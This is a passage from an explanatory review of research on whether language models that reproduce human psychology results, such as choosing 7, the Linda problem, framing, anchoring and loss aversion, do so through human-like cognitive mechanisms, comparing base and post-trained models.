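# Language models that reproduce human psychology experiments, and whether they share human cognitive mechanisms

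## Same answers, different steps: the background

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often respond to psychology experiments much as people do. For example, both tend to pick 7 when asked for a number. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind, and pooled the replies with those of three earlier studies. Of the 1,770 people in total, 28.4% said 7, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked language models for a random whole number between 1 and 10. The most probable answer was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of chat model and prompt format.

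Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of how people pick numbers only partly fits the models. They conjectured that people want their answer to look spontaneous, so they reject digits that seem too obvious. This rules out the endpoints 0 and 1, perhaps the midpoint 5, and the even numbers and multiples of 3, which belong to familiar series, leaving only 7. When Ansari widened the range, chat models almost never gave the lowest or highest number, as the conjecture predicts, and between 1 and 100 they leaned towards odd numbers. But they showed almost no tendency to avoid the midpoint, and they avoided multiples of ten, which play no part in the conjecture. Their most common favourite between 1 and 100 was 42, which is even and a multiple of 3. It is probably popular because of Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it is the answer to everything. The models' answers also vary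 less than people's. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that most models, asked repeatedly for a number from 1 to 10, used only two or three different numbers. Among people, 7 was the most common answer but made up little more than a quarter of the replies.

Matches like the one on 7 are common. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication efforts covering dozens of psychology experiments. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects (the effect of one factor on its own) and 46% to 63% of the interactions (where one factor changes the effect of another). A *behavioural match* is agreement between a model's responses and people's in the same experiment. Some papers call this "behavioral alignment", which is different from alignment in AI safety, where the term means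 making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A behavioural match concerns only outputs, not the *mechanism*, which is the internal steps and representations a system uses to get from the question to its response. The number experiment suggests how much mechanisms can differ when outputs match.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the routine picks a stop token. Every possible answer to a fixed question therefore has a probability, which Ansari calculated directly instead of asking the same question thousands of times. The probability of the answer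 17 is the probability of the tokens that spell it, multiplied by the probability that the model then stops. Without the stop probability, the figure for the answer 1 would include cases where the model goes on to write 17.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text; given a question, it may well continue with more questions. *Post-training* then turns a base model into an assistant, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) or a vision model. It typically uses example conversations and rewards for responses that raters or automatic checks prefer. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, usually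 a far smaller one. Centaur, for example, was fine-tuned on ten million human choices.

A claim that "language models" behave like people in an experiment is incomplete without the kind of model, because post-training can create or strengthen human-like habits. Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions, and in every pair the post-trained model spread its answers less evenly. For numbers from 1 to 30, about 14% of the probability in the base version of Google's small model gemma-3-4b would have to move to make the spread even. For the post-trained version the figure was 97%, and when the reply had to begin with the word "Answer", nearly all the probability was on 17. Base models already gave the endpoints less often than other numbers, and post-trained models almost never gave them. Models avoided round numbers only after post-training.

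### Weak and strong equivalence

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use two mantelpiece clocks to illustrate the gap between behaviour and mechanism. The clocks look alike and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a digital chip. A person could use either clock to tell the time, but couldn't learn how the clockwork one works by opening the digital one.

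The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a second conclusion from this observation in the 1970s. If a process can run on different physical systems, then a difference in material does not show a difference in process. A brass clock and a steel clock, for example, can share the same clockwork mechanism. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) sets out the argument that a mind might run on silicon as well as on neurons, much as one program runs on different computers, and that psychology can study the process without waiting for neuroscience. So the fact that a language model runs on chips does not settle whether it shares human cognitive mechanisms.

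Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who wrote with Fodor, supplied the terms for the comparison, which Dawson (2013) explains in the textbook *Mind, Body, World*. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of steps, and those steps rest on the same basic operations. Weak equivalence does not imply strong equivalence, because infinitely many algorithms can compute any given input-output relation. For example, an early chat program called PARRY imitated a patient with paranoia by tracking levels of fear, anger and mistrust and adjusting its replies accordingly. Forty psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell it from real patients better than chance, but few people would conclude that paranoia consists of tracking those three quantities.

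Evidence for strong equivalence comes from comparing the steps a program takes to reach a solution with the steps a person takes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had a person talk aloud for twenty minutes while solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. They turned the 2,186-word transcript into a map of 238 states of the person's knowledge, including the dead ends. Dawson reports that a program of 14 rules accounted for 75% to 80% of that map.

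Researchers disagree about how strict the standard should be. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that a brain and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cannot meet Pylyshyn's requirement of the same basic operations, and that the requirement is irrelevant anyway. They would keep the term "strong equivalence" for a looser match between processes, with features such as trial and revision. For most experiments on language models, the useful standard is between these two and requires the same steps, whatever hardware carries them out.

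### Four ways a match can arise

The model and the people may share a mechanism. In the number experiment, that would mean something inside the model weighs candidate digits and rejects the obvious ones.

They may instead solve the same problem by different means. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives the example of birds and planes, which both fly even though birds don't burn jet fuel. Agreement is especially likely to arise this way when a task has a right answer. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator agree on 17 + 26 because only one answer is correct, so agreement on correct answers is little evidence of shared steps.

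A match can also come from imitation. The training text contains many descriptions of people choosing, arguing and making mistakes, and a model can reproduce what they do by predicting how such text continues. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) describes Centaur as finishing a story about a participant rather than taking part in the experiment itself.

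A model may also match human results through recall, which is narrower than imitation. Textbooks describe famous experiments together with their results, including the popularity of 7, and a model may simply reproduce the published finding. The exact study does not have to be in the training text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) cites a test in which language models saw two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real version more often than human experts did. The paper therefore proposes asking other language models to forecast the outcome of the study being reproduced, including, if possible, a model whose training ended before the study appeared. If their forecasts are correct, general knowledge of the literature is enough to produce the match.

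The four are not mutually exclusive. Training on human text might teach a model human-like steps, if going through such steps is a good way to predict what people write. A successful forecast also does not rule out a shared process, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* acknowledges, because a model that had the process would give the same answers.

### Four tests

Researchers have four main ways to tell these origins apart. The easiest is to change the wording or the conditions. Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning should barely affect people's answers, while altering a word or two in a way that changes the meaning a good deal should affect them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made alterations of the second kind in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* and found that models' answers, including Centaur's, diverged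 from people's. Such a divergence shows that the match was narrower than it had seemed, but it does not identify the mechanism. It may even mislead, because a failure can reflect the phrasing of a question rather than a missing ability, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. If the match survives on freshly written material, the model is unlikely to be recalling the original items, which is partly why *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment whose items were all new. Imitation and a different mechanism remain possible, so *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls prompting alone weak evidence about what a model represents.

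Comparing errors item by item is a stricter test than comparing averages, because two systems can both score 70% and fail on different questions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) includes error patterns among its criteria for judging whether a model is a plausible account of cognition. The most informative errors are those that no human method would produce. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Someone counting one by one has no reason to find 29 so much harder. The likely cause is that 30 appears more often in text, and the model's tendency to predict probable text affects its answers even in a task where probability should not matter.

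Shared errors are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. People often assign an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the same authors show that GPT-4's judgments break the rules of probability in a similar pattern. But the training text also contains human errors, so GPT-4 could be imitating them without sharing the flaw in reasoning that produces them in people.

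A third test is *ablation*, which means removing part of the input or the model to see whether the result depended on it. If people need the instructions to do a task, and a model still matches their choices without them, then the model must be using something else, perhaps a pattern in the earlier choices. Ablation is good at exposing such shortcuts but is weaker as positive evidence. If the model matches people less closely after information is removed, that information mattered, but the test doesn't show how the model used it. If the match persists, the model may have inferred the missing part from the remaining text.

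Finally, researchers can trace the computation inside a model in far more detail than they can in a person. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two versions of a question and copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, that activity helped to cause it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that such methods let researchers study a model's representations and algorithms as well as its behaviour. The methods require access to the model's weights, which many leading companies keep private. A model's written reasoning is not a substitute because, as Richardson and colleagues note, it is a partial and unreliable record of the computation that produced the answer. Even a complete trace would need to be compared with an account of the human steps, and Guest and Martin point out that researchers do not yet know,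 or agree on, what the brain's mechanisms are.

### Scoring a match

Many studies measure a match by the probability a model gave to what each person actually did. The usual score is the *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL: minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the responses. Lower is better. (Some papers, Da Pelo and colleagues among them, define it as the sum instead.)

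When a person chooses between two buttons, A and B, a model that guesses gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −ln 0.5, about 0.69, whichever button the person presses. If the person presses A on eight trials out of ten, in no predictable order, a model that always gives A a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 on each A and 1.61 on each B, an average of 0.50. No constant forecast can do better, so a good score may be well above zero when people are erratic. A model that always gave A a probability of 0.99 would be overconfident and average 0.93, worse than guessing. The guessing score rises with the number of options, to about 1.39 for four.

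An NLL usually comes from *next-choice prediction*, in which the model predicts a person's next response from their real earlier responses. A common task is the four-armed bandit, where a participant repeatedly picks one of four options and tries to learn which pays best. The model sees every choice and payoff so far and gives probabilities for the next choice. The person's real choice is added to the record before the next trial, whatever the model predicted.

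In an *open-loop simulation*, the model does the whole experiment alone. Each response depends on the model's own earlier choices and the payoffs they earned, so an early departure from human behaviour can grow. A model that predicts a person's next choice well may still do poorly here. For example, a rule that always gives a high probability to repeating the last choice would be good at predicting a participant who seldom switches, because after each switch it is given the participant's actual choice. If the rule ran on its own choices instead, it would keep repeating the first one almost to the end of the experiment.

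## Textbook bias problems, from GPT-3 to current models

Psychologists have collected many short problems that most people get wrong in the same way. These problems are useful for comparing language models with people, because shared errors are more informative than shared correct answers. But textbooks have printed the problems, the usual wrong answers and the explanations for decades, so a model may be recalling them.

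### The problems and the human errors

In the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about a woman who is outspoken, bright and politically active. They then judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so P(teller and feminist) cannot be greater than P(teller). Tversky and Kahneman thought that people replace the question about probability with an easier one about how well each option fits the description. They called this shortcut representativeness.

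The cognitive reflection test consists of three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Psychologists usually explain the error with *dual-process theory*, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). In this theory, "10 cents" comes from System 1, and people give that answer when they don't make the effort to check it.

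Framing problems describe the same outcomes in two ways. In one example, a disease threatens 600 people, and people must choose between a programme that will save 200 of them for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results of the original study, in which 72% of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when they were described as deaths. The standard explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

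*Anchoring* is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. In one experiment that Imperatrice and colleagues describe, legal professionals threw dice before proposing a prison sentence. The average sentence was 5.28 months when the dice totaled 3 and 7.81 months when they totaled 9. Some psychologists think people start from the anchor and adjust too little, while others think the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it.

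Most of these explanations are based on limits on human thinking: attention is scarce and checking takes effort, so people use shortcuts that usually work. Some psychologists object to calling the results errors. Their view, called *ecological rationality*, is that a shortcut should be judged by how well it fits the situations people actually meet, rather than by trick questions.

### GPT-3 and the trouble with famous problems

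Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave twelve such problems to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its other six answers were all mistakes that people commonly make. It gave the tempting wrong answer to the Linda problem and to all three questions of the cognitive reflection test. It also answered that a large and a small hospital were equally likely to record days on which over 60% of newborns were boys, although the small hospital is more likely to, because small samples vary more.

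Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like, but by a generous standard that counted any correct answer, even on problems that most people get wrong. In the card selection task, for example, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over A and 4, but GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7. In a problem about taxis, it also took into account how common each colour of taxi was, which people tend to ignore. GPT-3 made the human error on six of the eight problems that people usually get wrong.

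Small changes to the text broke the match. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. In the taxi problem, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, yet GPT-3 put the probability that a black cab had caused the accident at 20%. When the bat-and-ball problem was misworded to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. A person might miss that slip too, but someone who had just read the colours of the cabs would be unlikely to give black a 20% chance.

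These results suggest that GPT-3 was partly responding to the familiar wording. Researchers call the presence of test material in the training data *contamination*, and on bias problems it can make a model look either biased or rational. Texts about the Linda problem, for example, normally give both the popular answer and the correct one, so a model that recalls them could give either, depending on which its training made more likely.

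To avoid contamination, Binz and Schulz also generated new problems by computer. In more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. It showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people: a framing effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, and greater sensitivity to a difference between small probabilities (1% and 2%) than to the same difference between larger ones (41% and 42%).

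GPT-3 matched people less well when it had to learn from experience. In the *horizon task*, a participant sees four payoffs from two slot machines and then has either one or six free choices. With six choices left, trying the less familiar machine makes sense because there is time to use what one learns. People do this, which psychologists call *directed exploration*. GPT-3 did not, and the number of remaining choices had no detectable effect on its behavior. It tended to pick whichever machine had appeared more often, perhaps because a phrase that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again. It still lost less money than people did over the whole experiment, so a performance score alone would have hidden the difference in strategy.

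GPT-3 also failed a test of causal reasoning about substances in wine casks. In one version, substance A produces both B and C. Adding B by hand gives no evidence about A, so it should not change the estimate for C. In the other version, B produces A, which produces C, so adding B should make C more likely. People distinguish between the two versions in their answers. GPT-3 gave the same predictions for both, so its correct answers about adding B in the first version were probably accidental.

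### Intuitive errors that came and went

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) dealt with contamination by writing 150 new variants of the cognitive reflection questions. They gave these to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The smallest models mostly gave evasive or nonsensical answers. The tempting wrong answer became more common as the models grew, and the largest GPT-3 models gave it more often than people did, but it almost disappeared in later models.

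| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The same happened with 50 questions that contain a hidden false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, and people missed it 64% of the time. ChatGPT-4 caught it in 88% of the questions.

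Written reasoning explains a small part of the improvement from GPT-3 to the ChatGPT models, which could mostly answer correctly without it. GPT-3 usually answered in a few words, while the ChatGPT models wrote out their working, which could be a counterpart of System 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning in dual-process theory. Hagendorff and colleagues tested the effect of this working by changing the prompts. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were intuitive but wrong fell from 80% to 29%, but most of the algebra was bad and only 28% of its answers were correct. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 was about as accurate as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%.

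One possible explanation for the rest is practice on similar problems. GPT-3 could learn to answer correctly from worked examples placed before the question. Two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92% on puzzles like "5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes", but these can be solved by simply repeating the duration in the question. Bat-and-ball puzzles require a subtraction and a division, and GPT-3 needed 30 examples to reach 78% on them. If ChatGPT's training included many such puzzles, it could have learned the pattern in the same way. This explanation works less well for the Moses-type questions, which have little in common with one another.

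The comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the GPT-3 version in the table had already been trained on human ratings, and OpenAI later extended that training for ChatGPT. OpenAI also published too little about either model for outsiders to say what had changed. Size is an unlikely cause of the difference, because OpenAI said it derived ChatGPT-3.5 from that GPT-3 version.

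In 2024, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reported that the same generation of models answered less like people on a wider set of tasks. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people give. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of cases. GPT-4 gave the highest share of human-like answers overall, 73.3%, but that figure includes correct answers reached by sound reasoning.

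### Current models, bias by bias

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey so far. The researchers worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in the details by computer, and collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models. One scenario offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the surgeon with the 83% success rate counts as a framing error, because an 11% mortality rate means an 89% success rate. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of responses were consistent with a bias.

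Most models resisted confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, but representativeness misled even the strongest. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the best average, still gave a stereotyped answer in 28% of the representativeness scenarios. Larger models were generally less biased, although the improvement slowed above about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). More detailed prompts reduced most biases but made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain.

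These percentages measure departures from a standard of good reasoning, not similarity to human behaviour, because Knipper and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people. They also did not pair each scenario with a neutral version, so a small model that picked answers at random would look biased.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did use neutral versions, so it could measure the direction of each effect as well as its size. It tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 management scenarios. Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. For framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of past spending), all seven models leaned the opposite way. With five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

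Kraishan also tested whether a reasoning model's written thinking works like human System 2 deliberation, in which case more of it should weaken the biases. Reasoning models were no less biased than the most similar models without reasoning, and no model became reliably less biased as it produced more thinking. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but with so few scenarios, this could be chance (p = 0.057). Knipper and colleagues had found that models trained to reason did resist one bias, framing, much better than other models of similar size, but had no comparable advantage on the other biases.

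Contamination is still a problem with current systems. Imperatrice and colleagues studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev solved every cognitive reflection question they tried, including three they had adapted. They also gave it a Linda-type problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have an occupation or to have it and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 attempts, but got an edited version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Testing only the published problem would have made Jev look immune to the conjunction fallacy. Over 30 Linda-type problems, it broke the conjunction rule 54% of the time.

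Framing had almost no effect on Jev's choices in the original disease problem, but it still shifted the model's probabilities. Jev chose the certain option every time when outcomes were described as gains and 97% of the time when they were described as losses, whereas the share of people choosing it fell from 72% to 22%. Yet the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points. On an edited version of the problem, the same change in wording lowered that probability by 11 points, although a general human-like response to losses should have moved both in the same direction. Anchoring was more consistent with the human pattern but far weaker. Jev's implied sentence rose by 0.3 months between dice totals of 3 and 9, compared with 2.5 months for the legal professionals.

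The language of the question can matter too. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models often misjudged word frequencies as people do when they rely on how easily examples come to mind. On the card selection task, the models were more accurate than the human group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

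### Searching for a bias inside the model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for biases in the internal activity as well as the behaviour of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They sorted biases into four families, including judgment biases, such as anchoring, and response biases, such as picking the first option in a list. Telling a model to avoid judgment biases slightly increased them, but the right prompt considerably reduced response biases.

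Huang and colleagues then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. At first, the probes distinguished prompts containing a bias trigger from prompts with a warning against bias more than 99% of the time, but they were only detecting the presence of the warning. The researchers therefore added advice in the same format to both prompts, recommending the mental shortcut in one and cautioning against it in the other. The probes still averaged 97.8%. They could no longer rely on whether advice was present, but they may have been detecting which advice the prompt contained instead of a bias.

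A stronger test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Huang and colleagues subtracted the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, a technique called *activation steering*, and biased responses fell by 26% to 32%. However, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did better by only 1.6%. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Steering against judgment biases also lowered Qwen's scores on general ability tests by 19 percentage points. These results make it hard to attribute the effect to a separate mechanism for each bias, let alone a human one. Huang and colleagues use "cognitive bias" only for a pattern of behaviour, and they expect the underlying mechanisms to differ fundamentally from human heuristics.

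### Biases from pretraining and biases from later training

Researchers can also investigate a bias by finding out when the model acquired it. Early evidence pointed to post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions often showed stronger biases than their base versions. These included the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, and the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

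That result leaves open whether the tuning created the biases or brought out something already there. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on both its usual instruction dataset and the other's. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models that shared a dataset should have similar biases if the biases came from the instructions, while models that shared a base should if they came from pretraining.

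The shared base model mattered more than the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models fall into groups, sorting them by base model scored 0.104 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.028. A similar comparison of models built on Llama 2 and Mistral gave a result in the same direction. Even a score of 0.104 means the groups were loose, and the bias scores also varied with the random seed. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment cannot show which feature of the base was responsible.

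These findings are compatible with the sudden change in ChatGPT. Itzhak and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand examples, and they asked which models resemble each other, not whether enough training can remove a particular error. Companies now put far more effort into post-training, much of it aimed at correct answers. A larger test is needed to show how that affects human-likeness.

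### Psych-201: base models against their assistants

The most extensive comparison of base and post-trained models is by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They asked researchers to contribute experiments written out as text and assembled Psych-201, which holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. It is 3.5 times the size of its predecessor, Psych-101, and includes more children and people from more countries. Each record is the transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, the person sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for real words and another for invented ones.

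Binz and colleagues tested how well models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predict a person's next choice, using participants set aside for testing and scoring the predictions by negative log-likelihood. The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best, with an average of 1.557. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to the person's response, across tasks ranging from two-button choices to free word association.

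Post-trained models predicted people less well than their own base models in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the gap with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. If both groups' scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the worse group was worse than a random score from the better group about 53% of the time. The effects are small but notably consistent across companies, model sizes and kinds of post-training.

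The gap also grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen series. The d for instruction-tuned models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

Post-training changed which response the models expected from people, as well as how strongly they expected it. Post-trained models heavily favour one answer, which lowers their log-likelihood score when people are erratic. But if post-training had only made the probabilities more extreme, the models' top-ranked responses would have stayed the same, and so would their *accuracy*, the share of human responses that they ranked first. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on the experiments with a fixed set of options. The prompt format was not to blame, since wrapping the transcripts in the chat format that assistants normally use made the predictions worse.

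The gap appeared in every area of psychology in the dataset and was largest for reasoning and for experiments on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it. Post-training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

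Binz and colleagues also tried *persona prompting*, in which they placed a short interview before each transcript giving details about the participant such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This barely changed the predictions, with d between −0.02 and 0.02 depending on the model. It did not help even in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to vary with age. One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which might predict the next one better than age or nationality. The result concerns individuals, and a persona may still move a model's average answer closer to that of a group.

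*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. But in games played only once, post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models. They were also better about twice as often on simple choices between lotteries, and they did better in the first round of the longer games.

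Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people behave in each setting. In a simple game with no earlier rounds, people often act roughly as theory recommends, and post-training moves a model's predictions towards the recommended choice. After a few rounds, people begin to retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and base models predict this behaviour better. This may also help to explain the Psych-201 result. Its transcripts cover whole sessions, so most predictions come after a long record of the person's behaviour, and base models had the advantage when there was such a record.

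### What it means that training can remove a bias

A human-like error may have a human-like cause even if training can remove it, since people also improve with practice. Someone who has learned the trick behind the bat-and-ball problem may see the answer at once, but psychologists would still attribute the original mistake to System 1. Hagendorff and colleagues draw this parallel between practice in people and training in ChatGPT, although they note that researchers dispute how large and lasting the practice effect is in people.

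The removal does count against one kind of shared mechanism. If people make these errors because thinking takes effort, a model would share the cause only if it also lacked the resources to do better. ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about the same size as the GPT-3 version it came from, so it had about the same computation per token. Yet it solved most of the problems even when it had to answer immediately. GPT-3's tempting answers therefore probably came from a learned habit rather than too little computation. Kraishan found that extra thinking leaves biases in place, which also suggests that too little thinking is not why they persist in current models.

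Imitation explains more of the evidence. If base models copy human errors from text, the errors should fade as post-training rewards correct answers more strongly, and base models should remain the better predictors of people. Both have happened. But imitation doesn't rule out errors that persist, such as anchoring, which survived post-training in both Kraishan's models and Jev. It also doesn't explain how the base model makes its predictions. A network could predict the answer "10 cents" by recalling similar puzzles, or by crudely subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, as a hurried person might.

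Post-training could have replaced that computation or added another that overrides it. Itzhak and colleagues found that traces of the base model's biases persisted through fine-tuning, which makes the second possibility plausible. To determine which happened, researchers would have to trace how a base model and its post-trained version each process the same problem. Hagendorff and colleagues could not do this for GPT-3 and ChatGPT because OpenAI had not released either model's weights.

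## Loss aversion copied from reports about people

One way to test whether a model's bias comes from imitation is to change the information about people in its prompt and see whether its choices change too. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) did this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* for *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

### Measuring loss aversion

Loss aversion is part of *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. The theory is also the standard explanation of framing. In it, people judge gains and losses from a starting point, usually what they have now. λ (lambda) is the weight they give a loss relative to an equal gain. In the simplest version, winning G dollars is worth G and losing L dollars is worth −λL. A coin toss between the two is then worth ½G − ½λL, so a person accepts it if G is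 greater than λL. People with λ above 1 are loss averse, and people with λ below 1 are *gain seeking*.

Suppose someone who can win $6 on a coin toss accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses a possible loss of $5. The largest loss they would accept is between $4 and $5, so λ is between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the average, (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35.

Loss aversion differs from risk aversion. Someone who prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $10 or nothing is avoiding risk, but neither option involves a loss, so the choice gives no information about λ. Prospect theory explains this preference with a value curve that flattens as gains grow, so the second $5 adds less value than the first.

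### Why people might be loss averse, and whether they are

One explanation for loss aversion is emotional. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2019) reviews evidence that λ is related to how strongly people's bodies react to losses and gains, and that people can lower λ by deliberately regulating their emotions. Two patients with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, showed no loss aversion. Propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of noradrenaline, reduced loss aversion in some people. Language models have no obvious counterpart to these emotional and biological processes.

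Another explanation, *decision by sampling*, depends only on experience. In this theory, people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts that come to mind. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) give the example of $12, which beats two of the five amounts $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, so its value is 2/5. Bank accounts have more small debits than small credits, so a given sum ranks higher as a loss than as a gain. They tested the theory by varying the lotteries people saw. When gains ranged up to $40 and losses up to $20, the median λ was 1.79, but when both had the same range it was about 1. André and De Langhe (2021) objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different lotteries in each condition, so the results don't show that loss aversion disappeared.

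Some apparent loss aversion may be a preference for leaving things as they are. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists several features of experiments that make apparent loss aversion more likely, including presenting the safe option as the status quo.

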